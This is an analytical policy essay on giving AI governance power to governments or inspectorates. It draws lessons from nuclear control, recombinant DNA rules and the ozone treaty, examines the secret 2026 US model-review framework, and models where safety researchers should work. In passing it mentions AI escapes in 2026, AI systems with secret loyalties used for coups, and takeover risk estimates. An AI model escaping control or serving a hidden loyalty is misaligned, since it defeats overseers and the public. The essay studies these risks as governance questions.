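| When it was ending | By 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb | Within a few years of 1974, as the technique spread | From the mid-1980s, as stricter laws became likely |
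| What they tried to create | An international owner of dangerous nuclear plants | Safety rules for experiments | A treaty limiting production |
| Who received it | Nobody | The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | The treaty's members |
| What lasted | A weaker inspection agency | The rules, much relaxed | The treaty, much strengthened |

### Nuclear weapons, 1944 to 1946

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned that Britain and the United States were building an atomic bomb. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union, then their ally, and to start negotiating international control before anyone used the weapon. He warned in a July 1944 memorandum, quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace".

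According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and left the second meeting thinking he had made an impression. But in September the two leaders rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb project in order to seek an agreement on its control. In the same document, the *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), they ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". A Soviet spy had been reporting on British interest in a bomb since 1941, according to *The Nuclear Age* (Bischof, 2010), so the secrecy mainly kept information from Soviet diplomats.

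American officials knew their lead would be temporary. That same month Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. In a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944), Bush wrote that he was disturbed because Roosevelt seemed to have discussed post-war plans with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the subject. In April 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told the new president, Harry Truman, that the United States almost certainly couldn't keep its sole position indefinitely (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

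The scientists had been essential while the bomb was unfinished, but by June 1945 they could do little except advise. Seven of them in Chicago wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make it hard for other countries to trust the United States when it later proposed abolishing such weapons. Instead, they suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and afterwards rationing uranium or accounting for every pound of it. James Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Nine days later, the committee advising Truman reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

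The government made its own offer in 1946, beginning with *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two men who led the work. Barnard and colleagues expected other countries to catch up within five to twenty years, profoundly changing the situation. They thought inspection alone would fail, because countries that ran their own dangerous plants would remain rivals in a technology they could quickly turn to war.

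The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. This would make inspection easier, because any such plant under national control would be illegal, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and would still have plants on their own territory.

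The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages and could keep its bombs until late in the process. The officials who reviewed the report estimated that the first disclosures, which were needed to start negotiations, might save a capable rival up to one year of a five-year programme.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress respected, to present the plan to a new United Nations commission in June. Baruch added terms to the plan that no country could veto the punishment of a violation and that a survey of Soviet resources would come first. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with countries destroying their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. He also proposed keeping the veto. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while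 the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Bohr wrote his memorandum 61 months before the first Soviet test in August 1949. The United States made a formal offer 23 months after the memorandum. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took over many of the inspection duties planned for the authority, but not its ownership of plants. Rydell points out in *Going for Baruch* that the earlier proposals had said this arrangement, inspecting plants in national hands, would not work. The agency has lasted nearly 70 years, but Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that some countries that received help with peaceful nuclear programs, including India and Pakistan, later built weapons.

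### Could the Baruch Plan have succeeded?

Historians disagree about how much the American terms mattered. Many think Stalin would have refused any terms. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables in which Stalin, in November 1946, approved a call for permanent international inspection. But Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Holloway doubts the proposals show that Stalin thought an agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

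Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko blame both governments. They argue that Baruch's version "was never meant to be a serious proposal" that Moscow might accept. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke early in 1946, proposing to share atomic secrets would have been politically disastrous for Truman. They also think the bomb itself was the biggest obstacle, because neither country could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other was cheating, according to Bischof's review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (Times Higher Education, 2009).

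Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected to the order of the steps. He said the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States gave anything up. If talks had then collapsed, the United States would have kept its bombs and learned which Soviet sites to target.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The US military wanted enough access to rule out a secret Soviet programme, while Soviet leaders saw that much access as a basic threat to their security. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945. They caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

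Gentler terms probably wouldn't have saved the Baruch Plan in 1946, given the strong evidence about Stalin. The evidence that he would have rejected an approach in 1944, before the Soviet crash programme began, is weaker because Roosevelt and Churchill never tried the one Bohr proposed.

Even a signed agreement might not have lasted, because the plan relied on two false technical assumptions. Its designers thought they could "denature" nuclear fuel so that it would run a power station but not a bomb, which turned out to be impossible. They also thought uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling the mines was no longer practical.

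### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, they did. The first kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would use DNA from animal viruses.

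The letter also asked the NIH, the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee and write guidelines. The NIH created the committee that October. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that depended on risk. Riskier experiments would require more secure laboratories, and many experiments would also have to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The committee first met the day after the conference, and the NIH released the guidelines in June 1976.

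The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, the same interval as between Bohr's memorandum and Baruch's speech. The biologists succeeded partly because they were asking for much less. They wanted to resume their work under rules, and nobody had to give up a weapon. They also had a suitable recipient in the NIH, which paid for much of the research and could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants, without waiting for a new law or treaty.

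The NIH couldn't use this method against companies that had no grants to withdraw. Private firms such as Genentech, a biotechnology company that opened in 1976, followed the guidelines only voluntarily. Members of Congress proposed several bills to cover everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. The NIH started to relax the rules within three years, as experiments went ahead without the feared accidents.

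Critics such as the historian Susan Wright have argued that the scientists kept control of the subject by treating it as a question of laboratory safety. The Asilomar organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. On this view, the biologists handed over the part of the problem they were happy to have regulated. But the NIH gained a committee, a set of rules and experience in applying them, and it kept all three after the original scientists moved on.

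### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1990

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were drifting upwards and destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, but it spent the next decade opposing most regulation. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

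Governments first promised only to cooperate on research, in the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

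In early March 1988, DuPont still rejected a request from three senators to stop making CFCs altogether. Within three weeks, after a NASA-led panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would phase them out completely.

The company had commercial reasons to accept a treaty. It expected tighter American rules anyway, and a treaty would bind its foreign competitors too. It was also well placed to sell substitutes, but these cost more than CFCs, and few customers would buy them unless the law restricted CFCs. Only about 2 per cent of the company's revenue came from CFCs.

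Governments and the UN's environment agency created the treaty. DuPont contributed mainly by ending its resistance and by saying in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation made them worth developing. That gave negotiators some assurance that deep cuts were practical.

The Montreal Protocol lasted because its members could strengthen it. They can speed up cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote that binds every member, without each country ratifying the change. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every UN member state has now joined.

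### Two theories of lasting institutions

In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg asks why politicians would create courts that can overrule them. A party that expects to govern for ever gains nothing from such a court. A party that might lose the next election gains some protection from its opponents, so an independent court works like insurance. In a simplified form:

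value of the court = (chance of losing power × harm it would prevent) − (chance of keeping power × cost of being overruled)

Suppose a constitutional court would spare a ruling party 10 units of harm if the party lost power, but do it 4 units of harm if the party stayed. The party can then expect to benefit from the court once its chance of losing passes 4/14, or about 29 per cent. Ginsburg's cases fit this pattern. When South Koreans wrote their constitution in 1987, no party could be sure of winning, and they created a strong constitutional court. In Taiwan, where one party dominated, the court was weaker and gained power slowly.

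Institutions that a departing government sets up to protect its interests have to survive the next government. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalist party in the United States created 16 new judgeships and filled them before leaving office. The new Congress abolished the posts in 1802. But the Federalists had also appointed John Marshall as chief justice, a post that Congress couldn't easily abolish, and he served until 1835.

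John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) argues that a state that has just won a major war may do better to limit its own power than to dominate everyone else. Its advantage will shrink and domination takes a lot of resources, so it can accept limits in exchange for institutions that preserve an order it likes. Weaker states agree because the limits make the leader less likely to bully or abandon them. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which built the Bretton Woods financial system and NATO with its allies. Such arrangements can preserve influence for a long time, as Britain and France still have the Security Council vetoes they received in 1945.

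Both theories predict a handoff when an actor expects to decline, still has enough power to build an institution, and will value that institution's protection later. They differ on timing. In the insurance theory, a handoff becomes more attractive as defeat gets closer, whereas in Ikenberry's theory a leading state gets the best terms while it is strongest. An actor that waits until it is sure of losing may have no power left to bargain with.

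### How well the theories fit

The nuclear case fits because one condition was missing. Bohr and the Chicago scientists expected the American lead to end soon but had no power to give it away, while many of the officials who had that power expected a long monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb the next year. Baruch's plan also failed to offer what Ikenberry thinks weaker states need, because the Soviet Union would have had to expose itself before the United States accepted any limits.

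DuPont fits the insurance theory well. It expected to lose the argument over CFCs at home, and a treaty protected it from competitors who faced no such rules. The biologists fit it less well. They were better off with rules they helped write than with rules Congress might impose, but most of the political pressure came after the 1974 letter, which seems to have been mainly about safety.

A state that expects to lose an advantage can also become more dangerous, because it can use the advantage instead of passing it on. During the American nuclear monopoly, several generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Three famous cases are too few to show how often this happens, or how often declining actors do nothing.

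### How far the comparison extends to AI

| | Nuclear weapons, 1946 | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | CFCs, 1987 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | One government with the bomb, one determined rival | A small but growing number of laboratories | A few large producers | A few leading labs, mostly in two countries |
| Visibility | Large plants and detectable explosions | Ordinary laboratories | Gases that anyone can measure in the air | Large data centres, but not what their chips are doing |
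| Profit at stake | Little yet | Little yet | About 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue | Most of the business of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Speed | A four-year monopoly | Spread over several years | Damage over decades | Large changes within months |
| Did the recipient exist? | No | Yes | Partly | National governments do; an international inspectorate doesn't |

The row on the number of actors is the most encouraging, since a few labs and two governments could still settle much of the matter among themselves. Profit is the least encouraging, because a lab that stopped building stronger models would have no obvious replacement to sell, whereas DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements to the same customers. A lab that led in safety tools might, however, profit from a law requiring them.

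CFCs were also much easier to monitor than AI. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that somebody was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of the emissions to eastern China. Air samples can't reveal a secret training run. Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear developments are easier to verify than AI. They also say that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so a government has less reason to settle for what it has.

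Public fear helped the attempts in 1946 and 1987, when people had seen Hiroshima and the Antarctic ozone hole. The attack on Hugging Face and the other escapes of 2026 caused a milder fear of AI, and the companies' requests for pacing came soon after some of them. The insurance theory offers one explanation for those requests. A lab that expects a less careful rival to overtake it has good reason to want a regulator with authority over whichever lab is in front. Ikenberry's theory suggests a less flattering motive, that today's leading labs want rules that keep them in the lead. Legislators could test for this by asking whether a proposed rule would still suit its sponsor if the sponsor fell to third place.

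Speed may matter most. The biologists had the quickest success of the three cases, and it took 23 months even with a small request and a willing agency that had money. Governments took 30 months to go from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. If the US government had started work on the July 2026 request at once and moved as fast as the NIH, it would finish in June 2028, after the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher. An existing agency can save some of that time. The NIH set up its committee within three months of the letter because it needed nobody's permission.

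## What if the recipient misuses the power or lets it lapse?

Suppose Congress creates an inspectorate that can enter any large data centre and block dangerous models. Five years later, it might have lapsed because its best engineers left for the labs and nobody replaced them. The largest companies might have captured it, so that it approves whatever they submit and makes trouble for their competitors. Or a president might be using it for other ends, such as punishing a company whose owner donates to the other party.

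Preventing one of these failures can make another more likely. If three officials have to agree before the inspectorate blocks a model, a president will find that power harder to abuse, but the inspectorate may never block anything. The influence over AI releases that the US government gained in the summer of 2026 offers some early evidence on all three failures.

### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models by 1 August but didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The White House then previewed the framework to selected technology companies, mostly leaving out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework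 is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and the framework's legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government soon released 132 pages but had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

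On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them. One is the seven-page framework, and another is a draft executive order that supposedly covers its legal basis. The other 28, nearly all emails, tell labs which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", that the partners' names came from the labs' confidential customer lists, and that the draft order was privileged. Some of this is reasonable, because if officials published the exact score at which a model counts as dangerous, developers could train their models to stay just below it. But the national security exemption covers only classified information, and Constantin had reported in August that the framework, unlike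 its benchmarks and thresholds, was not classified. Officials may have classified it since. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these arguments.

The list shows that officials tell labs which customers are cleared for early access, but not how officials choose them. There is no public evidence that they have favoured political allies. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the Republican National Committee gets the newest models before an election and the Democratic National Committee doesn't, and under the present rules the Democrats might never find out.

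The evidence of capture is also mixed. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that a review designed together with the companies under review can't be independent. But officials would have had trouble writing workable tests without consulting the labs. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that officials also planned to exempt lower-cost open models. That would help some of the large labs' competitors.

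Officials can unintentionally treat companies unequally when the requirements for approval are unclear. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The framework may have settled this in August, but only people who have read it can tell.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence tests models for the government. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has roughly 30 staff, according to CNN. An Associated Press report, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put its yearly budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few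 months later, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Officials told it to pause public reports while they carried out the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The framework was the last thing that order required, according to the Center for American Progress, yet the centre still wasn't publishing three months after the framework was finished.

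In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

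Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Nobody has shown that a finding was altered, but outsiders can't check while the centre publishes nothing.

The centre may still be testing, since it has a role in the framework, but it clearly no longer has permanent leadership and has stopped reporting to the public. The rest of the government's AI policy has also depended heavily on a few people. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, coordinated the agencies involved for eight months, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that staff upheavals left.

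### How restraint concentrates power

A government that uses chip registers and monitoring to enforce a limit on training could also use them against anyone who needs compute, including a newspaper, a university or an opposition party.

Secret criteria make it easier for officials to misuse their power. Suppose two companies' models get the same score on a classified hacking test. Officials approve one and ask for "further safeguards" from the other, whose chief executive has criticised the president. The second company can't prove discrimination, because it doesn't know the threshold or its competitor's score.

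Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes a style of government in which the state controls access to things people need and uses that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The June order fits this description because it doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long early access can last, so in principle the government and a few partners could keep a model to themselves indefinitely. That didn't happen with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the government cleared for broad launch within two weeks of its limited release.

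Pre-release approval also lets officials demand concessions. A 2022 rule in China only required companies to register their algorithms. China later added security assessments for generative AI, and regulators withheld approval until models matched "core socialist values", according to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. Loesel fears that an American president could similarly ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. In May he recommended a safer alternative, in which labs keep giving models to the Commerce Department's centre voluntarily. The White House's later plans for the centre suggest that a voluntary system can come under political control too.

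In the worst case, someone uses AI to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but that advanced AI could do their work instead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about AI systems built to obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest models. They consider both heads of companies and heads of state a danger.

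Governance tools mostly affect exclusive access to AI. A 30-day preview for government testers or a register of chips gives a government far less power than a coup would require. But if a government stopped everyone else from training stronger models and exempted its own armed forces, it would create the kind of gap in capabilities that Davidson and colleagues fear. An agreement on restraint therefore has to cover the governments that enforce it.

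A government could also become less trustworthy after it receives these powers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits instead of people's work would have little incentive to keep representing its citizens. If that is right, safeguards are easier to establish now than later.

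### Would companies be safer holders?

If governments didn't have these powers, companies would still decide when to release a dangerous model and who gets it first. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Anthropic. An OpenAI executive quoted by Just Security said of release decisions that "we don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally".

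If one lab refuses a customer, the customer can go to a competitor, but they may have nowhere to go if the government refuses them. A government can also fine or imprison people. Government and corporate power may also combine if the leading labs accept supervision in return for protection from newcomers.

US officials have already controlled releases without a new law, forcing the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June. The Center for American Progress accepts that this action may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Without such a law, officials would keep most of their present influence without those limits.

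### A promise as permission to continue

A promised handoff, like preparations for restraint, can lead developers to take more risks. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a lab's next model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and four more months of safety work would reduce that to 6 per cent. The government promises an inspectorate that would reduce the chance to 4 per cent if it worked, so the lab skips the extra work.

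chance of disaster = 10% − (6 percentage points × chance that the inspectorate works)

If the inspectorate has an even chance of working, the chance of disaster is 7 per cent, so the promise has made things worse. The promise helps only if the inspectorate has more than a two-in-three chance of working.

It is hard to tell whether this is happening. No lab announced a slowdown after the July 2026 request for government help, but perhaps none would have slowed down without the request either.

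Governments can also make the mistake of relying on companies. In September Trump asked the leading labs for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. Each side could end up relying on the other. To avoid this, a lab could promise to keep its own limits until officials had shown they could do the job, for example by finding a dangerous ability that testers had hidden in a model. The lab would lose some of its lead if the officials were slow.

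### What safeguards cost

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A director with a fixed term and a budget set years ahead | Lapse and political pressure | The government can't quickly replace a poor director or move money in an emergency |
| A duty to publish rules, decisions and reasons | Favouritism and capture | Staff time; developers learn more about how to pass the tests |
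| Several recipients | Misuse by any one of them | Slower decisions and more people who could leak secrets |
| An expiry date | Permanent misuse | The power may end when people need it most |
| Powers that apply only under stated conditions | Use for unrelated ends | Officials can't act on a danger that nobody foresaw |

Money is the easiest of these to provide. Matching the British institute's funding would take about $80 million a year, less than half a per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Congress could raise it through a compulsory levy on large developers, so that neither the president nor a single lab could cut it off. Protecting the director from dismissal is harder, because American courts have become less willing to let Congress limit the president's power to remove officials.

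A duty to publish has to be automatic, because information requests are slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request, almost as long as six 30-day reviews. Officials could publish the criteria and the reasons for each decision within a month, and keep only the test questions and technical details secret.

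The effect of giving the power to several agencies depends on how they vote. Suppose each agency independently has a 10 per cent chance of blocking a safe model and a 20 per cent chance of failing to block a dangerous one.

| Who has to agree to block a model | Blocks a safe model | Fails to block a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| A single agency | 10% | 20% |
| Either of two agencies | 19% | 4% |
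| Both of two agencies | 1% | 36% |
| Any two of three agencies | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Requiring two of three agencies to agree protects against both misuse and lapse better than relying on a single agency, though it means waiting for a second agency. But the agencies have to be independent of each other. The four federal offices that Protect Democracy sued, for example, all answer to the president. A state regulator, or a foreign body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would be a better check.

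Expiry dates suit emergency orders better than inspectorates. An inspectorate that Congress had to renew every two years, with an 80 per cent chance of renewal each time, would have only a 33 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. Its staff would start looking for other jobs well before each vote.

Stated conditions limit officials only if outsiders can read them, and the framework's thresholds are classified. Conditions can also be too narrow. Anthropic's draft bill would have let officials act only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, which might have stopped them from acting on a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help build a worse one.

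Congress could combine several of these safeguards and still let officials act almost as quickly. Officials could block a model immediately if it met published conditions, but the order would end after 30 days unless a court extended it. This would still leave room for abuse, since the June controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days and would have ended before any court had to approve them. Requiring officials to publish their reasons within 48 hours would at least have let Anthropic and Congress challenge those reasons while the models were still offline.

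## Should people working on AI safety move to the actors that will keep their leverage longest?

Many people who work on AI safety have jobs at the leading labs. If developers lose their leverage first, these people might do more good in a government, an international body or an independent organisation that checks on the labs. The argument for moving has four premises:

- Developers' leverage is shrinking.
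- Another actor will keep its leverage for longer.
- People can move their effort from one to the other.
- An extra person achieves more at the other actor than at a developer.

People working on AI safety should work wherever they would achieve more, whether that is in government or at a developer, and even if that actor's leverage is shrinking. How long each actor keeps its leverage matters only if it changes what an extra person can achieve.

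### Why a closing window may call for more effort now

Competition clearly limits what developers can do for safety. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that the race pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. But developers' leverage over their own models may still be growing as those models become more dangerous, and an actor whose leverage is shrinking may still have more than anyone else.

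Suppose a researcher can spend three years on AI safety. A year of work at a developer is worth 2 units this year and nothing after that, while a year of work in a government is worth 1.5 units in any of the three years.

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Stay at the developer for three years | 2 |
| Move to the government now | 4.5 |
| Stay for one year, then move | 5 |

The researcher should work with the developer first, while it still has leverage, because the government will still have leverage next year. This order changes if the government work has a long lead time, as setting up a chip inspectorate would.

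Early safety work also has more time to be useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. The paper is about compute, but the reasoning applies to people too, since what they learn this year can make every later AI model safer.

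### Why a long window may be worth little

Leverage is the most an actor could do, so a person choosing where to work also has to consider how likely the actor is to do it. Suppose a government could reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points but has only a 4 per cent chance of ever doing so, while a lab could reduce it by 2 points and has an even chance of doing so this year. The expected reduction is 0.4 points from the government and 1 point from the lab.

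If the government instead had a separate 4 per cent chance of acting in each of the next five years, it would have an 18 per cent chance of acting at some point, and the expected reduction would be about 1.8 points. A long window therefore has almost no value unless the people in charge might change their minds.

People can also work on changing those minds. Benton thinks the technical means of holding back AI are achievable but the political will is missing. He doubts that will change while outsiders can't see what is happening inside the labs, which is one reason he was moving to METR.

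Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ties the best work to the amount of political will:

| Plan | Who acts | What they have to work with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years for safety work |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's compute |
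| E | Almost nobody | Very little, so the priority is to increase political will |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. Government action would therefore be very valuable, but Greenblatt recommended working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend on company staff and leaders.

On these estimates, a campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely, and Plan E one point less likely, would reduce the overall risk by roughly 0.68 points. Technical work would achieve as much if it reduced the risk under Plan D by 1.7 points and there were a 40 per cent chance of ending up with that plan. Which of these is easier depends on the person and on current politics. Greenblatt has since helped with "AI 2040", which recommends a version of Plan A, according to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*.

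### What an extra person achieves

An actor's leverage is only one of four things that determine how much an extra person achieves there:

| Factor | Meaning | Example in a government |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | How much the actor could change the outcome | It can order every lab on its territory to stop |
| Tractability | How much more the actor does when capable people work on it | Political appointees might ignore an official's test results |
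| Crowding | How many people already do the same work | The Commerce Department's testing centre has only about 30 staff |
| Personal fit | How good this person would be at the work | An excellent programmer may be bad at drafting regulations |

Moving to an actor that will keep its leverage for longer does not directly give a person more influence over what that actor does. An official whose reports nobody reads achieves little, however long the government keeps its powers.

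Crowding depends partly on who would otherwise do the job. Suppose a researcher does 10 units of useful safety work a year at a lab, and her replacement would do 8. If she leaves, the lab loses only 2 units. If she could do 4 units in a government post that would otherwise stay empty, she should move, even though she would get less done there. But if her replacement would do only 3 units, the lab would lose 7, and she should stay.

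Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, expects whoever takes an alignment job in place of someone worried about AI to be just as skilled but not to care about existential risk. That person might patch the faults of existing models instead of doing research that could also apply to superintelligence. Halberstadt therefore wants people who worry about AI to take alignment jobs at the labs, but to announce in advance what would make them resign. The argument is convincing for jobs in which staff choose their own research, but much less so where a manager assigns the work, because the replacement would then do much the same thing.

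### Dividing 100 people

A simple model shows how far a fall in developers' leverage should change where people work. Suppose 100 people can work at either developers or governments, and that four times as many people at one of them achieve twice as much:

total achieved = (developers' weight × √people at developers) + (governments' weight × √people at governments)

Each actor's weight combines its leverage and tractability over the time left. The best split puts people at each actor in proportion to the square of its weight, because an extra person would then add the same amount at either one. With weights of 2 for developers and 1 for governments, the squares are 4 and 1, so of 100 people, 80 should work at developers and 20 at governments. If developers' weight falls to 1, the best split is 50 and 50.

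Declining leverage therefore supports moving only 30 of the 80 people. In this example, moving everyone would be a much bigger mistake than moving nobody. If nobody moved after leverage fell, the total would be 13.4, which is 5 per cent below the best possible total of 14.1. If everyone moved to governments, the total would be 10, which is 29 per cent below it.

The result depends on how quickly each extra person becomes less useful. If extra people were always as useful as the first, everyone should go to whichever actor had the higher weight. If returns diminished faster, as the logarithm of the number of people, the original split would change from 80 and 20 to 67 and 33. Either way, equal weights would give no reason to leave developers with no safety staff.

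### Retraining and inside knowledge

People who move have to learn a new job. A researcher who joins a ministry may need a year to learn its procedures, its laws and whom to ask for what. If three years remain before the window closes, that leaves two years of useful work, so each person who moves counts as two-thirds of a person. The best number to move then falls from 30 to 14. If all 30 moved, the total would be slightly lower than if nobody did. If retraining took 18 months, the best number would be zero.

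Leaving also hurts the colleagues who stay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research depends on trust and long-standing teams, and that frequent departures can interrupt projects.

But somebody from a lab may know things that other officials don't, such as which test results a company tends to leave out of its reports. If each former insider retrained for a year and then did the work of one and a half ordinary officials, the extra work would exactly make up for the lost time, and 30 people should move after all.

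But that knowledge goes out of date, so officials also need people who are still inside the developers. Suppose developers had no leverage of their own, and total leverage were the square root of the number of officials times the fourth root of the number of insiders. Quadrupling the officials would still double the total, and quadrupling the insiders would raise it by 41 per cent. The best split of 100 people would then be 67 officials and 33 insiders.

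| Situation | Best number at developers | Best number at governments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' weight is 2, governments' is 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Both weights are 1 | 50 | 50 |
| The same, but retraining takes a third of the time left | 66 | 34 |
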